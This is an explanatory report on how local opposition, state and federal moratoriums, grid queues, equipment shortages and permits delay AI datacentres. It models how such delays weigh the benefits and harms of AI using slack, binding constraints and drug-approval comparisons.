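# How delays to AI from safety caution, regulation and datacentre opposition affect its benefits and harms

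## What it means to delay AI, and when a delay costs anything

Artificial intelligence (AI) goes through many steps before it reaches users, and any of them can be delayed. A town council may refuse a datacentre, or a grid operator may have no power to spare. A company may hold back a finished model for more testing, or a law may require an approval that takes a year. People call all of these delays, but one may postpone medical treatment for thousands of people while another may only change where a datacentre is built.

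### From building site to everyday use

The chain starts with a datacentre, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes as a warehouse of specialised chips that uses as much power as a small city. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. The computing power that the chips supply is called compute. A site's size is usually measured by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, each 1,000 MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site in November 2026, which serves Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

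Gigawatts are only a rough guide to compute, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI therefore also measures compute in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It expected the most powerful site of 2026 to have the compute of 1.4 million H100s, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites of mid-2024.

A developer such as OpenAI or Google needs compute to train a model and to run it whenever somebody uses it. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, frontier models (the most capable at a given time) also improve through better algorithms and larger, better datasets. So a datacentre that opens late may slow the next model without stopping it, and in the meantime there is less capacity for people who want to use the current one.

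The same report found that AI could converse fluently in many languages, write computer code and solve graduate-level problems in mathematics and science. Frontier models have since become much more capable. As of December 2026, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They can also exploit software flaws that no one has yet fixed. *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this as an urgent gap in governance.

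None of this helps anyone outside the company until deployment, when the developer makes the model available. Some developers prefer a staged release, to a few users first and then to more as evidence about safety comes in. Diffusion follows, as the technology spreads through firms, public services and households. CSIS compares diffusion to water percolating through rock, which moves unevenly and depends on pressure, rather than to a flood.

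Each kind of delay affects a particular stage of AI development or use. A refused datacentre permit or a late electrical transformer delays new compute, which affects the public only through the later stages. When a developer holds back a finished model, the capability already exists, but outsiders have to wait for it. An approval rule may delay only one use. For example, a hospital might have to wait for permission to use a model to read scans while everyone else continues to use the same model to write software.

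### Postponed, cancelled, moved or never realistic

Counts of troubled datacentres tend to combine delayed projects with blocked or cancelled ones. Fortune (2026) reported 75 American projects "delayed or cancelled" in three months, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 "blocked or delayed" in the next three. Readers can learn almost nothing from these combined totals about how much compute was lost, or for how long.

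A postponed project still opens, but later than planned. The clearest example is Project Jupiter, a datacentre campus in New Mexico for the software company Oracle. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, put its price at $165 billion. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that customers would get capacity there in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, expect the campus to first have power in 2029.

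Whether a datacentre is late depends on when the measurement starts. Strictly, time to power runs from a project's approval until its chips are running. Epoch AI measures from the start of construction, which leaves out any months between approval and groundbreaking. Knuhtsen and colleagues measure from the purchase of the land and find that delivery can take more than four years.

The research firm Relae counted 16 cancelled datacentre projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*. Local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew five. However, Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers who withdraw before a vote, so that opponents elsewhere have no public refusal to cite, and then file again in a friendlier county. The delay to AI is then the time between the original project's planned opening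 and the new one's, which may be a few months or nothing.

Some projects were never going to happen on the advertised date. Data City was to be a 5 GW campus with its first 300 MW running in 2026, yet satellite images showed no physical progress. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 GW of new connections from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. According to Latitude Media, such numbers are high partly because developers announce many projects in parallel to find out which one gets permits and power fastest. Cancelling the surplus projects does not delay any AI model.

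SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the article by Knuhtsen and colleagues, sells datacentre forecasts, so it has a clear incentive to discredit its competitors' figures. But its account of Project Jupiter relies on regulatory filings that anyone can check, and it does not deny that real projects are delayed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported, using a rival firm's data, that more than a quarter of the 110 datacentres due to open in 2025 were delayed.

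### What a late benefit costs

Suppose an AI system brings a benefit at the rate b(t), where t is the time in years since its release. The unit might be lives saved per year. Now let the system arrive d years late and keep everything else the same. By a date T years after the original release day, the punctual version would have been in use for T years and the late one for only T − d. Both go through the same early stages, so those cancel out. What remains is the last stretch of the punctual path:

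**loss up to T = ∫ b(t) dt, with t running from T − d to T**

If the benefit levels off at B per year, that last stretch eventually falls entirely on the level part, and the loss settles at d × B. This calculation uses no discounting, so a life saved in ten years counts as much as a life saved today.

Take a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year in full use, and postpone it by six months. The cost is half a year at 10,000 lives a year, or 5,000 lives. It is tempting to think that slow uptake softens this, since hardly anyone would have received the treatment in its first six months anyway. Slow uptake changes only when the loss falls. If use climbs in a straight line and reaches its full level after four years, the toll builds up like this:

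| Time since the original release date | Lives lost so far to the six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 940 |
| 2 years | about 2,190 |
| 4 years | about 4,690 |
| 4½ years and after | 5,000 |

If something better replaces the treatment after two years, and the delay doesn't affect when that replacement arrives, the toll stops at about 2,190 lives, partway down the table. This matters for AI because new models soon replace old ones. Delaying a model that would be useful for only a year loses far less than d × B, unless the delay also pushes back its successors.

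In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the same geometry for civilisation as a whole. He plots the value of each moment as a curve, so total value is the area under the curve and a delay shifts the curve to the right. If the end date stays fixed, a small delay reduces total value by roughly the length of the delay times the gap between the final level and today's level. The loss doesn't depend on the curve's shape between those levels, just as it didn't depend on the speed of uptake.

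Health researchers have done this calculation for real drugs. In *Impact of Market Access Delays on Time to Patient Access*, Crean, Parry and colleagues (2026) studied five cancer medicines in Canada and five European countries. They multiplied the number of new patients per year by the gain in survival and by the wait between approval and public funding. The wait averaged 17.7 months, and the loss averaged 3,391 life-years per medicine in each country. Most of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, which makes all five medicines. Their method also assumes that every eligible patient would have received the drug, so the true loss is smaller wherever uptake levels off before reaching all of them.

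The same calculation can also estimate the benefit of moving faster. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates that approving the breast cancer drug trastuzumab a year sooner would have given 9,106 patients in North America 0.40 more years of life each, or 3,643 life-years in total.

### Binding constraints

Delaying one step by six months often delays the benefit by less than six months. If the treatment would have waited three months for the factory anyway, the six-month delay postpones the first patient's treatment by only three months and leads to 2,500 deaths instead of 5,000.

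Project planners call this spare time float, or slack. GAO's *Best Practice 7*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, defines it as the time an activity can slip before the finish date moves. With a float of f, the loss from a delay of d is (d − f) × B if d is longer than f, and zero otherwise. A step with no float is a binding constraint, which means that it determines the finish date and easing any other limit would not bring that date forward.

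Project Jupiter is an example of this. Oracle had planned to generate electricity on site with gas turbines but could not get permits for them in time, so in April 2026 it switched to fuel cells, which produce a fraction of the emissions. The switch removed one obstacle but did not bring the opening date any closer, because the fuel cells also need gas, the gas needs a new pipeline, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found no pipeline route that avoids a full federal review.

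A step has float, meaning it can run late without delaying the whole process, only if it runs alongside other steps. When steps follow one another, the time each takes adds to the total. Crean and colleagues found that in France, assessors took two months on average to judge a new cancer drug and another 27 months passed before public funding began, so patients waited through both. Germany normally pays for such drugs from the day of European approval, while the assessment and price talks go on, so a slow assessment need not keep patients waiting.

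The same distinction applies when users are slow to adopt a model. If hospitals start retraining staff only after the model is released, a six-month delay to the model also delays the retraining by six months, and patients benefit six months later. If hospitals have already started retraining and need another year, the model can be six months late without delaying the benefit to patients.

Blame is also hard to assign when two constraints bind at once. Suppose a town's moratorium, a temporary freeze on construction, ends in the same month that a datacentre's late transformer arrives. The town can truthfully say that its freeze caused no delay, because the site had no transformer, and the manufacturer can say the same of its late delivery, because construction was frozen anyway. The freeze and the late delivery together caused the whole delay, and removing only one of them would not have shortened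 it.

### When the same delay holds back harm

A release can start harms as well as benefits, and a delay postpones both. If the harm levels off at H per year, the same formula applies to it, and the net loss from waiting is d × (B − H). When the harm is larger than the benefit, this loss is negative and waiting does good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of releases that let anyone download and run an AI system. In the model, benefits and opportunistic misuse both begin at release, and a separate term covers harm that builds up before release.

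A delay may give people time to reduce a harm as well as postpone it. Suppose the treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year also kills 1,000 through a side effect, and six more months of testing would halve that number. The wait loses 4,500 lives on balance but then saves 500 in every year of full use, so it makes up for the loss after nine years. If doctors would have found the same remedy after two years of full use without the delay, the wait never makes up for the loss and leaves 3,750 fewer people alive. The effect of a delay therefore depends heavily on what people learn during it and whether they would have learned it anyway.

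The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had both delays that caused harm and delays that prevented it. *Deadly Overcaution*, a polemic from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, recounts examples of each. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval of the sedative thalidomide while she looked into reports of nerve damage. The next year news broke that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey had been investigating a different danger, but the delay gave time for this one to come to light, and the United States largely escaped the thousands of cases that occurred abroad.

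The agency later held back beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, for about ten years, partly over a suspicion that some caused tumours. William Wardell, a scholar of drug regulation, estimated that one of the drugs could have saved 10,000 American lives a year.

Timing can also determine whether a delay helps or harms. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause lowers the total danger if it comes early and raises it if it comes late. The value of a delay also changes if progress itself may end in catastrophe. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that if speeding everything up by a year also brings humanity's end forward by a year, humanity simply loses a year. Delaying everything by a year would then add one.

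People who want AI sooner argue that if it will one day cure disease on a large scale, each month of avoidable delay loses a month of those cures at their eventual full rate. They add that the resulting deaths go unnoticed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes the same argument about drugs, saying that a regulator who approves a harmful one faces hearings and headlines, while the families of people who died waiting never learn that there was a drug to wait for. Advocates of speed also see AI as a contest between countries. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", in a post quoted by Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. On this view, companies that sell unsafe products already face civil and criminal liability, and engineers can work out how to make powerful models safe as they build them. TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center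 bans will cause damage* reports a warning from Amazon's cloud division that refusing datacentres now will do harm that "lasts generations".

People who want AI later argue from irreversible harms. An existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it, rules out any later recovery, whereas a delayed cure still arrives, so even a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe can outweigh a large and certain loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely, and that the top companies should stop putting their vast compute into better models. He and others doubt that the companies will slow down on their own, given that investors expect a return on more than $7 trillion of investment over five years and that it is increasingly hard to see how models reach their answers. Governments also cannot count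 on having proof in time. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by IISD, says that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

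## Local opposition and datacentre moratoriums

A datacentre developer needs several permissions before it can build, many of them from local officials. Zoning rules set out what an owner may build on each plot. If they already allow a datacentre, the developer needs little further approval. Otherwise, the council or county board must first rezone the land or grant a special exception, which gives opponents a chance to stop the project.

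### How opponents stop or slow a project

Opponents often start with the public hearing held before officials vote on a datacentre application. The hearing does not bind the officials, but they will later need the same residents' votes. A refusal has no expiry date, although the developer can submit a revised plan or go to another county.

A county can also change its rules so that more projects need a vote. Loudoun County in Virginia, the largest datacentre market in the world, decided that it could not lawfully freeze applications. It instead removed the automatic right to build datacentres and required developers to seek special approval, according to *Moratorium Nation* by the legal researcher Bommarito (2026).

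Other opponents go to court. The civil rights group NAACP sued Elon Musk's xAI after Memphis residents objected to the gas turbines at its datacentre, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) describes. Lawsuits can take years, and the developer can usually keep building unless a judge orders it to stop.

In some places, residents can bypass their officials with a ballot measure, which stays in force until repealed. After the November 2026 elections, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reported 46 local measures against datacentre development that had passed or were about to. At least 17 were outright bans on large sites.

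A moratorium stops officials from accepting or approving applications for a set period, usually so that they can write permanent rules first. DeKalb County in Georgia adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 in response to a proposed datacentre campus on about 95 acres. Brooks County, also in Georgia, chose three months, according to *Georgia Moratoria*. California cities can impose a moratorium for 45 days and extend it to about two years, according to GatherGov, which compiles data on moratoriums. Where state law sets no limit, Bommarito finds that courts most commonly uphold moratoriums of six months to a year.

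Some moratoriums end in new rules. One local government in Georgia replaced its freeze with zoning that allows datacentres in heavy industrial areas but requires tighter review and cooling systems that recirculate water. Officials elsewhere extend their freezes, and GatherGov warns that many moratoriums are starting to look like permanent bans.

Local governments have only the powers their state grants them. Thirteen states expressly authorise moratoriums by statute, while Pennsylvania and Virginia forbid them. Where moratoriums are legal, courts give officials wide discretion, and a challenger must show that the freeze is clearly arbitrary, which is much harder than showing that it is unwise. Challengers more often win on procedure, for example because a council passed a resolution when state law required an ordinance.

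Many moratoriums are also badly drafted. Bommarito analysed 348 moratorium texts, some of them about solar, wind and battery projects, and found that 59% did not define the use they restricted and 77% contained no exemptions. A developer that already holds permits may have a legal right to build, so a moratorium without exemptions can expose a county to a claim for compensation.

### State and federal freezes

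A governor can delay far more datacentre capacity than a county can, because state agencies issue the air and water permits that large sites need. New York was the first state to act. Its legislature passed a datacentre bill on 4 June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, and in July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing state environmental permits for datacentres that use at least 50 MW. The pause lasts up to one year, while the state's environment department works out what new rules it needs. Davis and Olson cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the order has delayed nearly 1 GW of capacity.

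Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report that AI advocates feared the order would embolden Democrats in other states. But the next big freeze came from a Republican, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, whose state stopped issuing environmental permits to datacentres on 21 September, in addition to auditing their requests to join the grid. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, add that Oregon, which had already frozen the use of state land, extended its freeze to air and water-discharge permits on 9 October. Oregon's freeze runs until July 2027.

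Maine nearly enacted a freeze before any of these. Its bill, LD 307, would have barred permits until November 2027. The legislature passed it on 14 April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. She objected that the bill did not exempt one project that had strong local support.

Bills in other states differ widely in what they would stop. The Rockefeller Institute lists a South Carolina bill that would cover datacentres of 5 MW or more, and a Vermont bill that would cover those of 100 MW or more but last until 2030. A Pennsylvania bill would impose a three-year moratorium and let municipalities prohibit datacentres, which they currently cannot even pause.

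In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause. It would cover AI datacentres with a peak load above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, which makes it partly a safety measure. Brookings wrote in July that the bill had gained little support because many members of both parties feared losing ground to China. However, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has also called for a national moratorium, and Democrats have since won both chambers. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

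### The surge of 2026

The most detailed record of local moratoriums is Bommarito's inventory. He collected about 4,400 original documents, used a language model to extract the terms of each moratorium, and reviewed the records by hand. By April 2026 he had found 222 moratoriums in 30 states, mostly on datacentres but also on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. Of the 213 with a recorded date, local governments enacted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. The highest state total he mentions for datacentre moratoriums is Michigan's 34, and Georgia had at least 24.

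The pace of new moratoriums then rose again. Davis and Olson charted datacentre-only data from a later version of Bommarito's dataset and found 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton 2026) reported that most states had at least one by August.

News stories give very different totals for datacentre moratoriums. The newsletter Interconnected runs its own dashboard of active moratoriums, while ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes places that have banned datacentres altogether.

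| Source | Date in 2026 | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnected | April | 55 | Active datacentre moratoriums |
| Bommarito | April | 222 | Datacentre, solar, wind and battery moratoriums |
| Brookings | July | at least 100 | Localities with a datacentre moratorium |
| Interconnected | August | 183 | Active moratoriums, including New York and Texas |
| Davis and Olson | October | over 300 | Local datacentre moratoriums |
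| ABC 10 News San Diego | October | nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or a ban |

The counts differ partly because of their dates, since a list from April omits moratoriums passed in the summer. A list of active moratoriums also leaves out expired ones, which a list of every moratorium ever passed includes. Counting bans as well as moratoriums raises the total. Every tracker also misses some places. *Known gaps and limitations*, published with Bommarito's data, warns that a rural township that adopts a 90-day freeze without publicity will very likely not appear in it.

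The total of "over 300" is probably too low. More than half of Bommarito's 222 moratoriums concerned datacentres, so there were at least 112 by April. Adding the 173 from June gives 285, without counting any from May, July, August or September.

None of these totals measures lost compute, because a township where nobody has ever proposed a datacentre counts as much as a county with several gigawatts planned.

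### What opponents object to

DeKalb County's moratorium lists typical local worries, including diesel generator exhaust, water demand, stormwater, noise and higher electricity rates. Brookings also cites climate change, job losses and the power of large technology companies. It rejects the claim that Chinese propaganda is behind the opposition, because residents have real concerns about power, water and the environment.

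The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers Until Public Protections Are* points out that a datacentre in one town can raise electricity bills for every customer of the same utility. This can happen because a utility recovers the cost of new power plants and lines from its customers as a group.

But a large new customer can also lower bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so that everyone pays $100 per megawatt-hour. A datacentre then buys another 5 million. If supplying it costs the utility an extra $300 million a year, the average price drops to about $87, because the datacentre helps to pay for the existing grid. If supplying it costs $800 million, the price rises to $120. Households fare worst if the utility spends the money and the datacentre never opens. Even the $300 million would then raise the original customers'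 price to $130.

So the effect on bills depends on what the new supply costs and who pays for it. A special rate that charges the datacentre for everything built for it would keep the households at $100 even in the $800 million case. Some companies have promised to cover such costs, and the Trump administration accepts that households need protection, but Brookings notes that the promises are voluntary. Barkin and colleagues expect developers to end up paying for the infrastructure they need anyway, and say that some already offer credits towards household bills.

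**Water** use varies widely between sites. Evaporative cooling consumes water continuously, while a closed loop reuses the same water but generally needs more electricity. Barkin and colleagues consider water studies manageable for many projects, depending on the cooling design and the local supply. This supports conditions on cooling more than a general ban, although a town with very little water may still have good reason to refuse a datacentre.

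**Air pollution and noise** are worst where a site generates its own power. In Memphis, people near xAI's turbines already faced an unusually high risk of cancer, and a community group began taking its own pollution measurements. A datacentre that draws its power from the grid normally runs its diesel generators only for tests and outages, so the Memphis case is weak evidence about such sites.

**Secrecy** makes all of these disputes harder to settle. Developers have often asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, though Amazon's cloud division and Google have started to drop them. Researchers cannot see the companies' data, so their estimates of datacentres' effects vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, held discussions with more than 150 people from industry, government, environmental groups and local communities. It warned, according to S&P Global,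 that places which do not deal openly with residents' concerns may lose public consent for later projects.

Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, wants to end tax breaks for datacentres. A tax break loses the state revenue only if the developer would have built there anyway. If the developer would have gone elsewhere, the state gains whatever other taxes the site pays. Companies therefore have an incentive to say they would have built elsewhere.

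*The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents to an NBC exit poll in November 2026 called datacentres a major or crucial factor in their vote. This doesn't show how many opposed datacentres, since voters who wanted more of them could have given the same answer. Local ballot measures are clearer evidence of opposition. Rike and Buchanan report that Ballotpedia, an elections website, expected 40 of 41 to pass. However, these votes took place only where opponents had enough support to get a measure onto the ballot.

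### How much computing capacity is late

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. That is roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. Data Center Watch also found active opposition groups in 49 states.

SemiAnalysis reached a much less alarming conclusion in October after reviewing the moratoriums project by project. It found about 21 GW of planned capacity in the areas they cover. Only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, were likely to open late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated that 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW would be delayed.

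Both can be right because they count different things. Data Center Watch includes every form of local opposition and counts a project's full value whether it is cancelled or delayed by a few months. SemiAnalysis looks only at projects in places with a moratorium and assesses whether their opening dates will change. If a council refused to rezone land for a 500 MW campus in a county without a moratorium, the campus would be in Data Center Watch's total but would not even be part of SemiAnalysis's 21 GW.

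If the county has a six-month moratorium but the campus will not need its next permit for a year, the campus counts towards the 21 GW but not the 2.3 GW, because its schedule has enough float to absorb the freeze. SemiAnalysis found that most of the exposed capacity either had float or was already legally protected. Some other sites were outside the area of the freeze.

The SemiAnalysis figure is more useful for estimating the supply of compute because it measures capacity and takes dates into account. But it understates total opposition, since it leaves out projects that officials refused in places without a moratorium and the permit freeze in Texas, the largest market. It is also hard to check because SemiAnalysis sells its site data to cloud companies, chip makers and investors, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model* page. Data Center Watch also sells its project list, and its free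 summary does not define how long a project must wait to count as delayed.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that opposition was mostly delaying projects rather than cancelling them. In February, the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database, according to Axios. Relae's count for the third quarter suggests that cancellations have since become more common.

SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2027 also differ because they cover different areas. The forecast of more than 50 GW of new capacity is for the whole world, although Davis and Olson cite it in an article about American construction. The 38 GW reported by Tom's Hardware fits the United States as a whole, since Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW in the top 20 states alone.

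The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that only about 25 GW would open in 2027, in response to an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, reply that just 40 campuses, most of them more than half finished, will supply over 24 GW. For Gerstner to be right, almost all other projects would have to be delayed. His estimate therefore looks too low, but half-finished buildings can still wait for power, workers or equipment, and more than half of the capacity in the current forecast has to come from other sites.

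### What the November elections changed

On 3 November 2026 voters elected several governors who had promised to stop or pause datacentre construction, including in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico. The winners in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. On 5 November the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 4%, which Stock and Thornton attribute to fears of tighter regulation.

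Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who backs a pause, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). These states hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41% of the national total, and Texas alone has 88.4 GW. Thomas writes for Cleanview, which sells data on datacentre projects. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* gives a figure of 12 states, because it includes candidates who were leading but had not yet won and anyone who had called for a pause.

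The 41% is a poor guide to how much compute will arrive late. It implies a national total of about 387 GW, more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028, so much of that capacity may never open even without a pause. The promises also concern new construction, so the 56.7 GW already being built is less likely to be delayed. Most of the promised pauses would last until new rules are in place. Amy Acton in Ohio, for example, wants a moratorium until datacentres meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs, using union labour and supplying their own energy.

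The elections will probably have little effect on capacity added in 2027, since builders had already started on about three-quarters of what was due that year in the top 20 states. The effect on 2028 is much less certain, because most of the projects due that year have not begun construction. Barkin and colleagues forecast 62.2 GW of American additions in 2028. Just before the vote, they estimated that about 30 GW of that capacity was in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause. The amount actually delayed should be smaller, since not all of those candidates won and some projects already have the permits they need.

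Texas matters most, with almost 30% of the 2028 total. Hinojosa has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans, but Republicans still control the state senate, so she will need a deal with them. The regular session runs from January to the end of May 2027. The freeze that began in September 2026 will last about eight months if it ends with the session, or almost a year if it continues until new laws take effect in late summer. An earlier deal would shorten it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also think chips could become scarcer than datacentres in 2027 and 2028. In that case, a Texas site could open a few months late without reducing the supply of compute, because its chips would not have arrived sooner.

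## Grid connections, power equipment and permits

A developer with land and planning approval still needs electricity, and getting it often takes longer than constructing the datacentre. A 1 GW site draws as much power as a typical nuclear plant produces, and few grids have that much to spare. The developer can wait for a grid connection or generate power on site, but on-site generation has its own delays.

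### How a site connects to the grid

The developer first tells the local utility how much power the site needs, where, and from what date. This request joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for the grid operator to study and connect them. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site on it to check whether the lines and substations could carry the extra load at peak times, and whether the grid would stay stable if a line failed or the datacentre suddenly switched off. Finally, they list the upgrades needed and estimate their cost.

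An upgrade may be a new substation next to the site or a transmission line many miles long. The United States built an average of 700 miles of these lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year in the five years before, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. If the region also lacks enough generation, new power plants must connect too, and they have their own queue. In 2024, American plants larger than 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval and another 35 months to start commercial operation.

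The site also needs transformers to lower the voltage from long-distance lines to a level it can use. Manufacturers build large ones to order, and a shortage of one small part can delay the whole transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that suppliers were quoting delivery times of three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated connector inside the transformer. New factories will take time to help. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

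The last step, energisation, can also take months. The utility switches on the connection, and the developer tests the power and cooling systems. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months and to have 100 MW running by the end of 2025. Some suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling equipment took much longer than building the shell. In mid-December only about 25 MW was running. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

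Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected these waits from the International Energy Agency, local reporting and industry analysts:

| What the developer is waiting for | Reported wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection, United States overall | 1–3 years |
| Grid connection, northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| Grid connection, United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Grid connection, Netherlands | up to 10 years |
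| Large transformer, North America | over 2 years on average, up to 5 |
| Gas turbine of about 50 MW or more | 2–3 years or more |

These waits can overlap, because a developer can order equipment while the grid operator is still studying its request. The largest companies reserve transformers well before construction starts. Suppliers of on-site power systems commonly ask for 10 to 15% of the price upfront to reserve a place in the queue. Equipment shortages therefore mostly raise costs for rich developers, but may delay poorer ones by years.

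### Generating power on site

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a site generates itself instead of drawing it from the public grid. It usually comes from gas turbines or engines, and American developers can typically get it in one to two years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it can let a datacentre start operating a year or more earlier. Elon Musk's xAI used mobile turbines to get its first Memphis datacentre running in a few months and connected it to the grid later.

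Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 59 datacentres, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, plan to build some of their own power. However, the risk analysis firm Occam Edge counts only 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW, where on-site generation would be the main supply. Most operators see on-site generation as a temporary source until they are connected to the grid, because it generally costs more per unit of electricity.

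The equipment is also getting harder to find. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, and so do fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Nevokshonoff's *Cracks in the Pipe* reports that Bloom Energy promises power from its fuel cells in as little as 55 days.

Temporary generators that can be delivered quickly save a developer time only if the permit to run them arrives well before the grid connection. In July 2026 Georgia's environmental regulators ordered VoltaGrid to stop installing gas generators next to a datacentre in Covington, after local activists sent them aerial photographs. According to S&P Global, VoltaGrid had no air permit for the 33 generators, which were meant to supply 90 MW until the site joined the grid in about a year.

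On-site power can also be less reliable than grid power. A grid draws on many power plants and can usually make up for one that breaks down, but an isolated site needs spare generators or batteries. In July 2026 a small off-grid datacentre in Virginia lost power from its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators, and nearby residents complained of burning lungs. OpenAI's much larger Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling. So a site can open on schedule but supply less compute than planned.

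### What the Texas queue measures

Datacentres accounted for more than 87% of the 410 GW in the Texas grid connection queue in April 2026, or roughly 357 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW as "phantom" demand from projects they do not expect to be built. The remaining 46 GW or so is still more than half the state's record demand of about 85 GW.

The surplus requests can delay the real ones because grid engineers have to study projects that will never open. If they plan upgrades around a project that later withdraws, they may need to repeat the work.

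A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, made it harder to file speculative requests. Developers must now document their control of the site, pay at least $100,000 for the study, and accept terms that let the grid operator cut their power when supplies are short. The fee is trivial for a datacentre that costs billions, but a speculator who files 20 requests has to pay at least $2 million and show control of 20 sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings slowed after the law took effect. If the queue shrinks because speculators drop out, journalists may describe the missing gigawatts as cancelled, even though the real projects could connect sooner.

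In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the requests, a month before the state froze environmental permits. The audit could remove phantom projects that joined the queue before the law did much to discourage them. But if the grid operator stops processing requests while it checks them, real projects will have to wait too.

The federal government has also tried to speed up connections. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider standard rules for connecting sites above 20 MW to the interstate transmission network. Under his proposal, sites that agree to use less power when supply is short would get faster connection studies. These sites may need fewer grid upgrades, because the grid doesn't have to supply all the power they want during the few hours of highest demand.

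### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter was meant to avoid the grid queue by generating all its power on site with gas turbines. The campus covers about 1,400 acres near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, and its four large buildings would draw about 2.45 GW to run AI systems for OpenAI.

In November 2025 the developers applied for air permits for two separate power plants, East and West. Under US air pollution law, a plant that can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally counts as a major source and faces a more demanding review. The developers requested limits of 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for East and 249.97 tons for West, almost 500 tons in total. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, New Mexico's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that limits so close to the threshold would not be enforceable.

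The department accepted the applications as complete in January 2026 and was due to decide by 22 April. In March it moved the deadline to 21 July and ordered a public hearing. It had received about 7,155 comments, and the developers were about to change their plans. The turbine shortage had also made the design uncertain. West was to have 34 turbines of two models, and the number of each would depend on what the developers could buy.

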